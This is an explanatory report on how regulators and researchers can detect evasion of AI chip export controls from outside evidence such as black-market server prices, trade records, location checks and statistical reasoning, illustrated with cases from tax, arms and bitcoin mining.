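# Detecting Evasion of AI Chip Rules from Outside the Chip: Prices, Listings, Power Use and Model Releases

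## Chip rules, the ways around them, and what a regulator cannot see

AI chip export controls are government rules on who may buy, hold or use the processors that train and run large AI models. The United States, whose companies design most of these processors, has restricted their sale to China since 2022, and a smuggling trade has grown up in response. Evasion means getting, moving, altering or using a chip in breach of a rule, so legal workarounds do not count. Chips do not ordinarily transmit their location or workload to any authority. Investigators, journalists and researchers therefore look for outside signals of evasion, which they can observe without access to the chip: black-market prices, sellers' listings, customs records, the power and heat of data centers, and AI models that seem to need more computing power than their makers could lawfully have.

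An AI accelerator is a processor that carries out thousands of calculations at once, which suits it to training and running AI models. Most of the accelerators at issue come from Nvidia, a California company, and computing capacity is commonly measured against its H100. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is the capacity of one H100, so 100 chips that are each half as fast equal 50 H100e. The unit usually counts only arithmetic speed, not memory or the links between chips, which also matter a good deal in practice. US regulators use "total processing performance" (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak rate of operations by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 has a TPP of roughly 16,000. The later H200 has more and faster memory, but its TPP is the same because its arithmetic speed is the same.

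### The US rules, 2022 to 2026

The US government began restricting Nvidia's best chips in August 2022, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. On 7 October, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, released the first general rule. BIS added new categories to its list of controlled goods, restricted items bound for Chinese supercomputers, and claimed jurisdiction over more products made outside the United States, according to Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China* (2022). BIS needed this foreign jurisdiction because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced chips.

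The 2022 test covered a chip only if it both computed fast and exchanged data fast with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower links, and Chinese companies bought them lawfully. On 17 October 2023 BIS replaced the link-speed test with a measure of processing power per unit of chip area. The new rules covered less capable chips and more countries (Mondaq, 2023). BIS (2023) cited military planning, electronic warfare and facial-recognition surveillance as its reasons. From mid-November 2023 exporters also needed a licence to supply any company, wherever its premises were, if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries, which BIS calls Country Group D:5, include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

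For China the answer to a licence application was normally no. BIS relaxed this on 15 January 2026, in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP and below 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 and the MI325X, from its American rival AMD, both fall under those limits. The conditions are demanding:

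- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment before it leaves.
- The buyer must screen its remote users, and the applicant must list those from China, Russia and six other places.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States. A re-export to China from a third country still faces a presumption of denial. Two H200s could therefore sit in the same rack in Shenzhen, one licensed and the other smuggled through Malaysia, and a photograph would not show which was which.

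In the spring of 2026 exporters were unsure whether the 2023 requirement on Chinese-owned companies still held. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration had made it part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that scheme. According to Quartz (2026), the answer would determine whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries like Malaysia could buy high-end chips there. On 31 May 2026 BIS stated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the requirement had applied continuously since November 2023, though bona fide data-center operators could keep using chips already in place until further notice.

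The largest change was BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which BIS announced on 15 November 2026 and brought into force on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is, or belongs to, a US-headquartered company and the supplier reports the transaction. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities. The rule also formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule.

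Its main new provision covers remote users. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data center, anywhere in the world, will give companies from Macau or the D:5 countries access to more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that this is about 750 H100s or H200s. The total includes all "linked" data centers that share work. The rule can also apply to chips installed years ago. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator needs permission when it later turns its chips over to such customers. Data centers that already served them have 90 days to obtain a licence. Commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or posts for users, are exempt.

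Lawyers disagree with BIS about what the law was before that date. BIS presents the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls". But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity fell outside the export regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the agency's claims about past arrangements as "significant but contestable". Because the earlier advice is hard to reconcile with BIS's current position, it is sounder to treat renting abroad before 19 November 2026 as a legal workaround, unless the chips had reached the data center in breach of a rule or the customer was barred for another reason.

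### Rules inside the chip

Export rules work through fear of prosecution. A government can also have the manufacturer build a limit into the chip. A locally enforced rule is a limit, such as a speed cap or a required licence key, that the chip applies to itself without reporting to anyone.

Offline licensing is an example, though so far only a proposal. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version that a manufacturer could add to existing chips by updating their firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. It works like a prepaid electricity meter. The owner gets a digital key from the licensing authority and loads it onto the chip, which sends no data back to the authority. The chip checks that the key is genuine, runs until the allowance is used up, and then stops until the owner loads a new key.

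The scheme needs three hardware features, which Petrie considers relatively common:

- firmware verification, so that the chip runs only software its maker has approved;
- rollback protection, so that the owner cannot reinstall an older version without the lock;
- secure memory that keeps its contents without power, so that switching the chip off does not wipe the record of what it has used.

Chips with all three could support offline licensing within a year, on Petrie's estimate.

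Each feature can also be attacked. If somebody defeats the lock, the chip keeps running without keys, and the regulator receives no record of this because the design has no channel for sending one. The authority might notice that an owner has stopped asking for keys, but owners also stop asking when a chip fails or goes into storage. Working offline makes the scheme tolerable to customers who do not want an American agency watching their machines, but it also hides breaches from the regulator.

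*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a wider family of such measures, including chips that disable themselves after an unauthorised move, a lapsed licence or signs of tampering. It concedes that these measures do not give perfect security and aims instead to reduce the expected number of smuggled chips that still work. That is a sensible aim, but it leaves open how anyone would learn the number. In one variant, the chip alerts the authorities when it detects tampering, so the scheme is no longer purely local.

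### Three routes of evasion, and the lawful supply

Diversion is moving a chip from its declared buyer or country to one that is not allowed to have it. Smugglers in a Texas case allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels on their shipments with the name of a company that did not exist. Unlocking is removing or defeating a locally enforced limit. Forbidden remote use is using a chip over a network, while it stays at its documented location, by a customer who is not allowed that computing power. A company can be suspected of more than one of these, as with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud provider that US authorities are investigating.

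These routes leave very different traces, so a method that works well against smuggling can be useless against remote use. Diversion involves freight, paperwork and payment, and the chips end up in a building with a power supply. An unlocked chip may stay with its lawful owner and leave no customs record. A trade in unlocking tools or an unusual price for locked chips would be a more likely sign. Remote use generates contracts, invoices and network traffic, but the data center keeps most of these records private.

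Chinese companies also have a great deal of legal computing power, from four sources. They hold chips bought before the relevant rule took effect, including the Nvidia chips with slower links that were on sale until late 2023. They can buy chips under licence. They buy accelerators from Chinese makers such as Huawei. They also rent computing power abroad. In Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data-center capacity, according to an S&P Global report that The Korea Times cites. Some of that rental has needed a licence since November 2026, but rental below the threshold or for recommender systems does not.

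The licensed supply is large, but its size is poorly known. Records released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee show that American chipmakers have approval to sell about 880,000 chips, including the H200 and the MI325X, to Chinese buyers. Approved chips may never ship, because the buyer may not place the order, the seller may prefer other customers, or Chinese authorities may discourage the purchase. The 50% condition also limits shipments. If all 880,000 chips fall under the January policy, the makers must ship at least 1.76 million of the same products to American customers before the last one can go to China.

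The gap between approvals and deliveries matters because one tempting way to measure evasion is subtraction:

*evasion = total computing power in use − (old stock + licensed deliveries + Chinese-made chips + permitted rental)*

All the terms are in H100e, and an outsider has to estimate every one of them. An error in any term on the right side carries into the result. If licensed deliveries could be anything from a handful to 880,000 chips, counting approvals as deliveries may conceal large-scale smuggling, while leaving them out may make legal deliveries look like smuggling.

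*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by the research institute Epoch AI that puts the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million or so belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unidentified owners. Chips are harder to locate than to trace to an owner, and the large data centers that Epoch AI had located and checked through public sources housed only 15% of the total. Epoch AI was looking for big, visible sites, and a government with subpoenas and informants should do better. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Ordinary small businesses probably hold most of these, but the count cannot show how many are held by others.

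### What telemetry would add

Device telemetry is data that a chip or its software sends out about the chip's location, state or use. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI to run Fleet Intelligence, a tool it introduced in 2025. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that the tool verifies which chips a provider has and where they are, for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia also promised to visit customer sites after delivery.

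Fleet Intelligence judges location partly from communication delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Any such check relies on the fact that signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a reply comes back after *t* milliseconds, the machine that sent it is at most 100 × *t* kilometres away. A reply that reaches a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds must come from within 400 kilometres, while a reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26. Adding delay can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not closer. An operator could still leave another machine in Singapore to answer for a chip that has been moved, so the reply has to carry proof that it came from that particular chip. The method is also too coarse to distinguish Singapore from neighbouring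 Johor.

This would be a real help in detecting diversion, because a regulator would learn roughly when a chip stopped answering from its approved site. At present it may learn nothing until a customs officer or an informant finds something. But the tool's reach is still small. Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000 data-center chips, which is about half of one percent of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted that the company has not disclosed enforcement procedures or penalties for providers that fail to comply. Chips smuggled before the requirement are unlikely ever to run the software. Location data also does little against forbidden remote use, since a chip can be at its approved site in Johor while running work for a customer who is not allowed to have it.

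For most chips, then, the evidence has to come from outside the chip. Regulators need it to determine whether evasion is happening or lawful trade could explain the same observation, who is doing it, down to the seller, carrier, data center or customer, and how much there is, in chips or in H100e. A signal may help with one of these questions but not the others. A street price far above the official one may show that somebody is smuggling without identifying anyone, while a seized shipment provides names and an exact quantity but leaves the total as uncertain as before.

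## When an outside sign counts as evidence

An outside sign is evidence of evasion only if it appears more often where there is evasion than where there is none. An H200 in a Shenzhen server room was strong evidence of smuggling until BIS relaxed its licensing policy, but it will be much weaker evidence if licensed H200s arrive in large numbers.

Four quantities determine how much a signal is worth:

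- Sensitivity is the share of evading cases in which the signal appears.
- The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases in which it appears anyway.
- The base rate is the share of all the cases examined in which evasion is really present.
- The likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. It gives how many times more probable the signal is when there is evasion than when there is none.

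Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, combines them. In its odds form it reads:

*odds of evasion after the signal = odds of evasion before the signal × likelihood ratio*

Odds compare the number of cases with evasion to the number without it. If 20 sites in 1,000 are breaking a rule, the odds that a site picked at random is breaking it are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a regulator examines 1,000 data centers, 20 of which hold forbidden chips. An aerial heat scan flags 18 of those 20 (90%) and wrongly flags 49 of the other 980 (5%), so only 18 of its 67 flags, about 27%, are correct. Bayes' rule gives the same result. The odds that a site holds forbidden chips are 1 to 49 before the scan, and multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 18 (0.90 ÷ 0.05) gives odds of 18 to 49 for a flagged site.

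Most of the flags are wrong because innocent sites outnumber guilty ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate produces many false flags. The scan is still useful to a regulator who can inspect all 67 flagged sites, since those inspections would find 18 of the 20 offenders. Only 2 of the 933 sites without a flag hold forbidden chips. But a newspaper that published all 67 names would accuse 49 innocent companies.

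The result depends heavily on the base rate. If 200 of the 1,000 sites held forbidden chips, the same scan would flag 180 of those sites and 40 sites without such chips, so 82% of its flags would be right. If only 2 sites held forbidden chips, fewer than 4% of the flags would be right. Chip investigators rarely know the base rate, and it depends on how they pick cases. It is probably much higher among sites an informant has named than among sites picked from a map.

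### Adding a second signal

Suppose the regulator also checks import records, and this check too catches 90% of guilty sites and wrongly flags 5% of innocent ones. If its mistakes have nothing to do with heat, the two signals are independent, meaning that among guilty sites, and among innocent ones, the scan result does not help predict the import result. The regulator can then multiply the likelihood ratios, which raises the odds from 18:49 to 324:49. About 87% of the sites that fail both tests hold forbidden chips.

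Suppose the regulator looks at electricity bills instead, again with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate. A site that lawfully uses a lot of power, perhaps to mine cryptocurrency, will be hot and have a large bill, so the same innocent cause sets off both signals. Say 40 of the 49 innocent sites that the scan flagged also have suspicious bills, as do 17 of the 18 guilty ones.

| Evidence | Guilty sites flagged | Innocent sites flagged | Share of flags that are right |
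|---|---|---|---|
| Heat scan alone | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Heat scan and import records, independent | about 16 | about 2.5 | 87% |
| Heat scan and electricity bills, shared cause | 17 | 40 | 30% |

The bills are as accurate as the import records when an analyst uses either alone. But if the analyst already has a heat scan, the bills multiply the odds by only about 1.16. An analyst who treated the bills and the scan as independent would claim 87% confidence when the correct figure was 30%. The same mistake is easy to make with press reports, since five newspapers that repeat one official's figure provide only one piece of evidence.

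### Detecting evasion without measuring it

A regulator may also want to know how many of the 1,000 sites hold forbidden chips. It can work backwards from the number of flags, provided that it knows both error rates:

*share evading = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)*

With 67 flags among 1,000 sites, the estimated evasion rate is (6.7% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 2%, or 20 sites, which is correct. If the regulator believes the false-positive rate is 4% rather than 5%, it will estimate 31 sites. If the true false-positive rate were 6.7%, 1,000 innocent sites would produce the same 67 flags.

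To measure evasion rather than just detect it, an analyst has to know how the signal relates to the quantity being measured. That relation also has to be the same in the setting where it was worked out and the setting where it is applied. Estimates of chip smuggling run into this problem when they assume what share of smuggled shipments the authorities catch.

A signal can detect evasion and still measure it badly, as trade statistics show. Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, compared what Hong Kong reported exporting to China in 1998 with what China reported importing from Hong Kong. In principle the two records should match. For each of 1,663 products, they subtracted the logarithm of China's figure from the logarithm of Hong Kong's and called the difference the evasion gap. The gap was larger for products that China taxed more, by about 3% for each extra percentage point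 of tax.

In 1996 Chinese tax rates within narrow furniture categories differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the gap was 64% higher for the most heavily taxed items than for the least taxed. After China made the rates uniform in 1997, the 64% difference shrank to about 3%. Clerical error is a poor explanation, because clerks have no reason to make more mistakes on items with higher taxes.

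Yet the size of the gap was useless as a measure of evasion. For a typical product, China recorded about 13% more imports than Hong Kong recorded exports, whereas evasion would make China's figure the lower one. The likely cause is re-exports. Hong Kong passed on to China more than five times as much from other places as it exported itself, and Chinese customs apparently recorded some of this as coming from Hong Kong. When Fisman and Wei kept only the products with a relatively high share of direct exports, Hong Kong's figure was on average some 77% above China's.

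The link between the gap and tax rates was more reliable. China taxed re-exports at the same rate as Hong Kong's own goods, so confusing the two saved no tax, and those errors should not have varied with the tax rate. That assumption let Fisman and Wei detect evasion despite the errors. But tax explained only about 2% of the variation in the gap among products, so a large gap for one product was very weak evidence against its importers.

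The relation also varied with the tax rate. It was close to flat at low rates and steep above the median rate of 34%. For goods with no tariff exemptions, a fuller version of the model gave an effect of about 16% per percentage point instead of 3%, though extreme values accounted for part of the difference. The 3% figure could therefore be badly wrong for another country or mix of goods.

The method also assumes the exporter's figures are correct, and later trade data are a reason to be careful when comparing gaps over time. Global Policy's *Is the US-China trade war spoiling international trade statistics?* describes a historic shift in the discrepancy between American and Chinese figures. One plausible explanation is that American importers began to understate their purchases to avoid the tariffs that started in 2018. If so, part of the fall in the recorded US trade deficit with China came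 from this underreporting. Customs data on chips have the same weaknesses.

### Arms makers' share prices

Investors may know about illegal sales before the public does. In *Detecting Illegal Arms Trade*, DellaVigna and La Ferrara (2009) therefore used share prices to look for breaches of United Nations arms embargoes on eight countries, including Angola, Liberia and Sudan, between 1990 and 2005. They chose 18 events that suddenly worsened or eased a war during an embargo, then tracked the share prices of 153 arms makers over the three days around each event, adjusting for overall stock market movements.

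When fighting gets worse in a country under an arms embargo, a law-abiding arms maker should lose value because the embargo will probably last longer, while a company that secretly sells to the combatants should gain. DellaVigna and La Ferrara found no significant effect for all the companies together. But when they separated the companies by the level of corruption in their home countries, they found that worse fighting lowered the shares of companies in low-corruption countries by 0.42 percentage points and raised those of companies in high-corruption countries by 0.73 points. They assumed in this estimate that events that eased a war had the opposite effect.

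War could also help arms makers without any breach of an embargo, because armies use up old weapons and must eventually replace them. But that should happen in any war, and DellaVigna and La Ferrara found no difference between the two groups of companies for events outside embargoes. They also repeated the analysis with 396 shifted dates, and only one produced a difference as large as the real dates did. Like a false-positive rate, these checks show how often the signal appears when the suspected cause is absent.

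The evidence is much weaker against any one company. When DellaVigna and La Ferrara tested each company separately, they found 23 cases in which a company's shares reacted suspiciously at least twice in the same conflict. These involved 19 companies, and 14 of the 23 cases came from low-corruption countries.

Chance alone would produce many individual suspicious reactions. DellaVigna and La Ferrara used a 10% significance threshold, so if that covers moves in both directions, about 5% of results should look suspicious by luck. With roughly 1,800 pairs of companies and events, that makes about 90 false alarms, compared with the roughly 150 suspicious reactions they counted. On this rough calculation, more than half of those reactions could be luck. They named no companies and offered the method as a way to choose targets for direct investigation.

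They also had no list of known offenders to check the results against. UN reports on embargo breaches mostly name brokers, and mention none of the publicly traded companies in the sample. *Arms imports in the wake of embargoes* (Bove and Bohmelt, 2021) notes that existing reports cover only a small fraction of the illegal arms trade. Without confirmed offenders and confirmed non-offenders, nobody can calculate the share-price test's sensitivity or false-positive rate for individual companies.

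DellaVigna and La Ferrara also estimated profits, at $1 million to $3 million a year for the median company. They had no data on how much each event changed the demand for arms, so they had to assume a figure. Assuming a 40% change, they estimated that the median company in a high-corruption country earned $1.73 million a year from breaking an embargo; assuming 20%, they estimated $2.17 million. The method also depends on investors being well informed, which they could not test. If investors wrongly believed that a company was selling illegally, its shares could react in the same way.

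### Bitcoin miners after China's ban

Bitcoin miners run computers that compete to solve puzzles in return for new coins. Most miners join pools, which combine their members' computing power and share out the rewards. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research group at the University of Cambridge, uses data from several pools to map where mining takes place.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* explains how Cambridge's map of bitcoin mining is made. Each participating mining pool uses its members' IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, to work out how its computing power divides among countries, and sends Cambridge only the totals. These pools have held between 32% and 38% of the world's bitcoin-mining power. The map assumes that they are representative and that an IP address shows where a machine is.

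China banned bitcoin mining in mid-2021. Its recorded share of the world's bitcoin mining fell from 34.3% in June to 0.0% in July, according to CoinDesk's *China Can’t Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022). The recorded share was still zero in August but rose to 22.3% in September.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) doubts that mining in China returned so suddenly, because miners would have needed time to find or build hidden sites on that scale. It considers it more likely that many Chinese miners had kept operating and used foreign proxy servers to appear to be abroad. Later they apparently became confident enough to use proxies inside China. CoinDesk gave a similar explanation, that miners hid their location while they feared the crackdown and stopped hiding it when they were less afraid.

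But part of the decline was real. The total computing power of the bitcoin network fell to 57 exahashes a second on 27 June (an exahash is a billion billion guesses at the puzzle) and did not approach its pre-ban level again until December, when it reached 194. Proxies cannot cause such a fall, because a machine with a false address still adds to the total. China's share was also dropping before the June crackdown, according to *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021). Some miners therefore shut down or moved while others hid, but the map cannot show how many did each.

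The map also placed 3.06% of world mining in Germany and 1.97% in Ireland, although the Cambridge researchers knew of no meaningful mining in either country. Those shares probably came from miners connecting through proxies there. This supports the proxy explanation but doesn't prove it, because Cambridge never saw the IP addresses and could not trace particular miners.

### How evaders adapt

Bitcoin miners normally have a reason not to disguise their location, because a distant proxy slows the connection and a miner whose solution arrives late can lose the reward. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance therefore expects its mining map to be reasonably accurate most of the time, except after a shock that changes the risks miners face. A ban is such a shock, so the map was least reliable when people most wanted to know what had happened.

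The same calculation applies to other evaders. Hiding a signal is worthwhile when it costs less than the penalty multiplied by the reduction in the chance of getting caught. In another invented example, if the penalty is $10 million and hiding lowers the chance of getting caught from 20% to 5%, an evader should be willing to spend up to $1.5 million on it. Hiding a signal gains the evader nothing until inspectors start to act on it, but then the benefit can quickly exceed the cost. Evaders can also spoil a method without knowing about it. The Chinese miners were presumably hiding from their own government, and the Cambridge map became less accurate as a side effect.

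Besides giving false addresses, evaders can adapt by splitting up their operations, as underground cryptocurrency miners in China did when they moved to small, scattered sites and used off-grid electricity. They can also pass off forbidden goods as permitted ones. Fisman and Wei found strong evidence that importers declared heavily taxed products as similar products with a lower tax. After accounting for this, they found no evidence that importers understated the total quantity.

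Evaders can also work where nobody is looking. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes an international inspection system that focused on the nuclear sites governments had declared. It repeatedly failed to detect undeclared sites, and Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite the inspections. Governments later strengthened the system, and Baker found no known major failures in the strongest version, though an undiscovered program would not be in the record.

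When evaders adapt, a failing signal can look like successful enforcement. Suppose the 20 guilty sites in the invented example install better cooling, and the heat scan now catches 30% of them instead of 90%. It flags 6 guilty sites and the same 49 innocent ones, so the total number of flags falls from 67 to 55, and the share that are right falls from 27% to 11%. A regulator who still believed in the 90% figure would calculate that only about 6 sites held forbidden chips and might conclude that violations had fallen by 70%, even though all 20 sites still held them. A clean result would also be weaker evidence that a site was innocent, since the scan would miss 14 guilty sites instead of 2.

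Regulators can slow this down by keeping their methods secret or changing them unpredictably. They can also use old records. Importers who filled in customs forms in 1998 probably did not expect two economists to compare them with Hong Kong's records, and could not correct them afterwards. But old records cannot reveal new evasion, and a secret method is hard for outsiders to check.

Signals that are expensive to hide are better to rely on. Even if evaders hide one, the expense makes evasion less profitable. That expense varies with the activity. Bitcoin machines can work separately, so miners can scatter them fairly cheaply. Training a large AI model usually requires thousands of chips in constant communication, and spreading them over many small buildings would slow the work and raise its cost.

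## Prices of smuggled, modified and unlocked hardware

Even smugglers who hide shipments from customs have to tell buyers their prices, so prices are among the easiest outside signals to collect. Since late 2025, journalists have paid particular attention to the price of a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, which Nvidia and its partners began shipping in September 2025 and which US rules bar from China. The usual measure is the price premium, which is the price of a restricted or unlocked product divided by the price of the same or nearest product in an unrestricted market, so a premium of 2 means Chinese buyers pay double.

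### Chinese prices from mid-2025 to November 2026

Chinese dealers were already selling the B300's predecessor, the B200, in mid-2025. The Financial Times put the price of an eight-chip B200 machine at 3 to 3.5 million yuan ($420,000 to $490,000), about 50% above the American price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*. The newspaper had sales contracts, company filings and accounts from people involved in the deals.

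Four industry sources told Reuters in April 2026 that the price of a B300 server in China had risen from about 4 million yuan in late 2025 to about 7 million, or $1 million, The Standard reported. Two of them said the American price had risen from about $500,000 to about $550,000. By June the price in China had passed 8 million yuan, according to several chip traders interviewed by the Financial Times, whose reporting is summarised in OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market*. The price of the RTX Pro 6000, a much cheaper workstation card with 96 gigabytes of memory, rose faster, from about 50,000 yuan at the start of the year to as much as 130,000, according to Thubron's account of the same interviews in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*.

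Most of the B300's price increase came later. *倒卖B300* (2026), an investigation of the Shenzhen trade by the Chinese business magazine Caijing, gives asking prices above 15 million yuan in September and above 17 million on 10 October. In November, a trader in Huaqiangbei, Shenzhen's electronics market, made some calls and quoted a Washington Post reporter about $3 million. According to The Insider's *WP*, the trader said the same server had cost $2 million two months earlier, which fits Caijing's September figure. Other sellers in the market wanted up to $3.4 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*. The New York Post found an offer at 23 million yuan on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and a trader who expected $4.5 million within two months, according to World Journal's *中國網紅秀Nvidia禁售伺服器 喊價300萬元 比美國貴5倍*.

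The table shows these quotes as premiums over the American price. Reuters' sources put that price at $500,000 in late 2025 and $550,000 afterwards, while the Financial Times used about $400,000.

| Date | Asking price in China for an eight-chip B300 server | Premium with Reuters' US price | Premium with the Financial Times' US price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan (about $570,000) | 1.1 | 1.4 |
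| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| June 2026 | over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| September 2026 | over 15 million yuan ($2.2 million) | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 10 October 2026 | over 17 million yuan ($2.5 million) | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| November 2026 | 20 to 23 million yuan ($3 to 3.4 million) | 5.5 to 6.2 | 7.5 to 8.5 |

The premium depends heavily on which American price is used as the baseline. Comparing the April premium from Reuters (1.8) with the June premium from the Financial Times (2.8) would suggest a rise of about half in two months, but on either baseline alone it rose by about a tenth. The two American prices could both be right, since servers with the same eight chips differ in memory, storage and network equipment, and large customers negotiate discounts. Nvidia does not publish a price, and the $500,000 to $600,000 that the Washington Post used is an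 estimate by Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution.

Tax also complicates the comparison. Goods that enter mainland China from Hong Kong as ordinary trade incur 13% value-added tax, and importers often pay it on these servers because Chinese law does not forbid their sale. American business prices normally exclude sales tax. If the 4 million yuan price of late 2025 included the Chinese tax, the server itself cost about 3.5 million yuan, or $500,000, and the premium on Reuters' baseline was almost exactly 1.

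### Asking prices and actual sales

Nearly all these figures are asking prices. The Washington Post's reporters could not confirm that anyone in the market had B300 servers, though they saw RTX Pro 6000 cards and RTX 5090 gaming cards, according to Dir.bg's *Американските санкции не спират търговията с чипове на Nvidia в Китай*. Sellers wanted a deposit before showing the servers. The New York Post could not verify the online offers either, and people in the trade warned it that many sellers were middlemen or scammers, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*.

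Caijing described the same problem from a broker's point of view. The broker heard that the owner of some B300s was staying at a Shenzhen hotel. He found 40 or 50 people waiting in the lobby and the street outside, and when he asked them, they all turned out to be brokers too. Former restaurant owners, gold dealers and bitcoin miners had joined the trade, and after almost two months this broker had not sold a machine. When dozens of brokers offer the same server, a survey of offers counts it dozens of times, and each broker has a reason to raise the price.

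Prices also differed by delivery time. Caijing saw a purchase contract from 8 September at 10.3 million yuan per server, tax included, for delivery in batches over four to eight weeks. Servers available immediately were then priced at over 15 million yuan, nearly 50% more. The lower price is better supported, because a written contract is better evidence than a quote at a market stall.

Buyers pay less for later delivery partly because the server may never come. That contract set a penalty of 5% for late delivery and 30% for selling the goods to another buyer. The broker explained that 30% is too little to prevent such sales. If a seller has promised a server for 7 million yuan and others will pay 13 million by the time it arrives, the seller can break the contract, pay the first buyer 2.1 million, and still end up 3.9 million better off. In his experience, the servers for immediate sale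 came from such broken contracts. If he is right, the headline price depends on a small number of machines that other buyers had already ordered.

Large buyers may pay yet another price. A salesman at a company that deals with Nvidia's distributors told Caijing that orders through what he called regular channels started at 128 servers. An order of that size is worth over a billion yuan at September's prices and would never be sold at a market stall. Private bulk contracts are probably the most effective way to keep prices hidden, and most of the volume may move through them.

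Court records offer a rough check on the quotes. Taiwanese prosecutors allege that a company called Feihu resold 74 B300 servers to Chinese customers between January and April 2026 at a profit of over NT$600 million, according to UDN's *高階AI伺服器非法輸出案起訴8人 美超微未涉案協理「因拿封口費」成被告*. That is about $21 million, or $284,000 a server. If Feihu paid the usual $500,000 to $550,000 for each server, it must have sold them for at least $780,000 to $830,000 each, or roughly 5.4 to 5.8 million yuan. That is between the 4 million and 7 million yuan that Reuters' sources quoted for the months on either side. The profit is only alleged, but prosecutors had no commercial stake in the price, so the figure supports the traders' account of that period. There is no comparable check on the prices from September to November.

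### What buyers are paying for

At $3 million, a server costs about $2.45 million more in Shenzhen than in the United States. If the price includes value-added tax, the tax makes up $345,000 of the difference. A smuggler's profit on the scale of the Taiwanese case would account for another $284,000. Brokers' fees add little, at least low in the chain, where Caijing's broker hoped for $5,000 per server. The remaining $1.8 million or so comes from a mix of greater risk, scarcity and speculation.

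One can put limits on the cost of risk. If the authorities seize a share *s* of all shipments and the smuggler loses the goods, the servers that get through must cover the cost of the others:

*break-even price = purchase price ÷ (1 − s)*

At a purchase price of $550,000, losing one server in five raises the break-even price to about $690,000. Losses would have to reach 50% to account for the June price and over 80% to account for a price of $3 million, so seizures alone are unlikely to explain the autumn prices. Smugglers also want compensation for the risk of prison, which this formula leaves out.

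The missing warranty, by contrast, should lower the price. Nvidia told Reuters that it gives no service or support to diverted systems, so the premium understates what a fully supported B300 would be worth in China.

Scarcity also has causes other than American enforcement. In April 2026, Nvidia's H200 had approval from the American and Chinese governments but had not shipped because they disagreed about the conditions. Chinese authorities also tightened control of H20 and H200 imports to push companies toward domestic chips, and traders said that this made the shortage much worse, according to World Journal's *Nvidia AI晶片在中國黑市價格翻倍 B300飆到800萬人民幣 需求仍強勁*. Chinese policy therefore accounts for part of the premium on smuggled American chips. One Shenzhen vendor sells to Russians and Iranians as well as Chinese buyers, according to Stan (2026), *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia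 B300s hit resale*.

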